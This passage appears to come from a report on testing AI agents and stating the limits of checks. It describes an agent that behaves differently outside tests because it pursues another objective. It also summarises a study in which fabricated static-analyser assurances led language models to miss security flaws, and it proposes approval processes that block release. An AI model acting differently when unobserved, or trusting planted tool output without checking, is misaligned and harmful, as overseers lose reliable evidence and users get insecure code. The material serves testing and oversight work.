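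Nobody can easily measure I for a robot with cameras or a chatbot that reads long prompts. The value of I depends on everything the agent observes, so a new building with different lighting raises it even if the agent has learned nothing about tests. The formula is still a helpful reminder to make tests resemble real use. A list of the known differences between the test and deployment is more practical for a statement of limits. Heron's list would include the simulator's perfect lighting, the absence of people and the robot's upright position at the start of every test.

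Santos-Grueiro distinguishes a fragile agent, which fails when a familiar cue disappears, from one that changes its behaviour because it pursues a different objective outside the test. Test results cannot show which kind an agent is. Evidence from inside the network might, but Santos-Grueiro notes that nobody has yet established that particular internal features correspond to reliably good behaviour.

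### Whether readers ignore disclaimers

Stating what a check cannot detect may be wasted effort if people skip disclaimers. This concern matters more now that language models also read the output of analysis tools and decide what to do about it.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how models treat a tool's output. In 16,572 audits across 11 model configurations, they asked models to judge whether C or C++ functions had a security flaw. Each function came with notes from a static analyser. Some notes were true, while others were fabricated assurances that a safety check existed or fabricated alarms that one was missing. A model could detect the false notes by reading the function.

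False assurances made models miss more vulnerable functions. In one comparison, deepseek-chat found 75 per cent of them with true notes but 64 per cent with false assurances about the same operations. For two other models, the drop was 19 percentage points. False alarms about secure functions never significantly lowered any model's accuracy and sometimes raised it, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

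The models' written answers fit this explanation. Deepseek-chat disputed a false alarm in 80 per cent of its answers but a false assurance in only 28 per cent. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim, it refuted 76 per cent of the false assurances and 79 per cent of the false alarms. It could usually recognise a false assurance but often didn't check. Lack of checking may not fully explain the gap, because the model was less likely to refute all the false claims about a function when they were assurances than when they were alarms.

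Liu and Gao found the same pattern in six of seven new models, after fixing their hypothesis and analysis in advance. False assurances affected those six more than false alarms did. The seventh labeled nearly every function vulnerable, whatever the notes contained.

A pass from a reward checker is an assurance, so these results suggest that a model reading "no idling flaw found" will tend to accept it without checking further. They also give the sceptic some support, because instructions to be careful did not work reliably. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64 to 82 per cent on the first set of functions, but only from 38 to 45 per cent on a new set, which could have been chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note didn't help either. The notes included a disclaimer that the analyser had not examined how functions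 call each other. The false claims were about something else, so this does not show that the models ignored the disclaimer, but it evidently did not make them suspicious of the rest of the notes.

A separate verification step worked better. The model first checked every note against the code, then judged the code's security in a second request with the refuted notes clearly marked. On 300 new pairs of functions, deepseek-chat's detection rate with false assurances rose from 54 to 66 per cent, and it did no worse with true notes. Another model improved by only 6 points, which was not statistically significant. In earlier trials, removing the refuted notes had helped less than showing that they were wrong.

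The study is only indirect evidence about how managers respond to statements of limits in a report. Its readers were language models judging short pieces of code, and its false notes were deliberate fabrications, whereas a statement of limits is true but may go unread. But Liu and Gao point to decades of research in which people also relied too much on automated aids and missed what the aids failed to flag. Some of that research found that explanations reduce this overreliance when they make the aid's answer easy to verify.

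The best reply to the sceptic is to make the statement part of the approval process, so that nobody has to remember to read it. Each row in Heron's table of undetectable failures can become a required field for a person's name, the test date and the result. The approval system would then block the robot's release while any field is blank. That way, "we have not tested the style network on harmful gaits" would prompt an investigation instead of being a caveat that people can overlook.

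A determined team could still fill the fields with useless tests. A reviewer can make this harder by rerunning one test chosen at random. Developers should also keep the list short. If every report has 40 rows, most of them irrelevant, people will soon fill them in without thinking, and the statement will become the standard disclaimer the sceptic had in mind.
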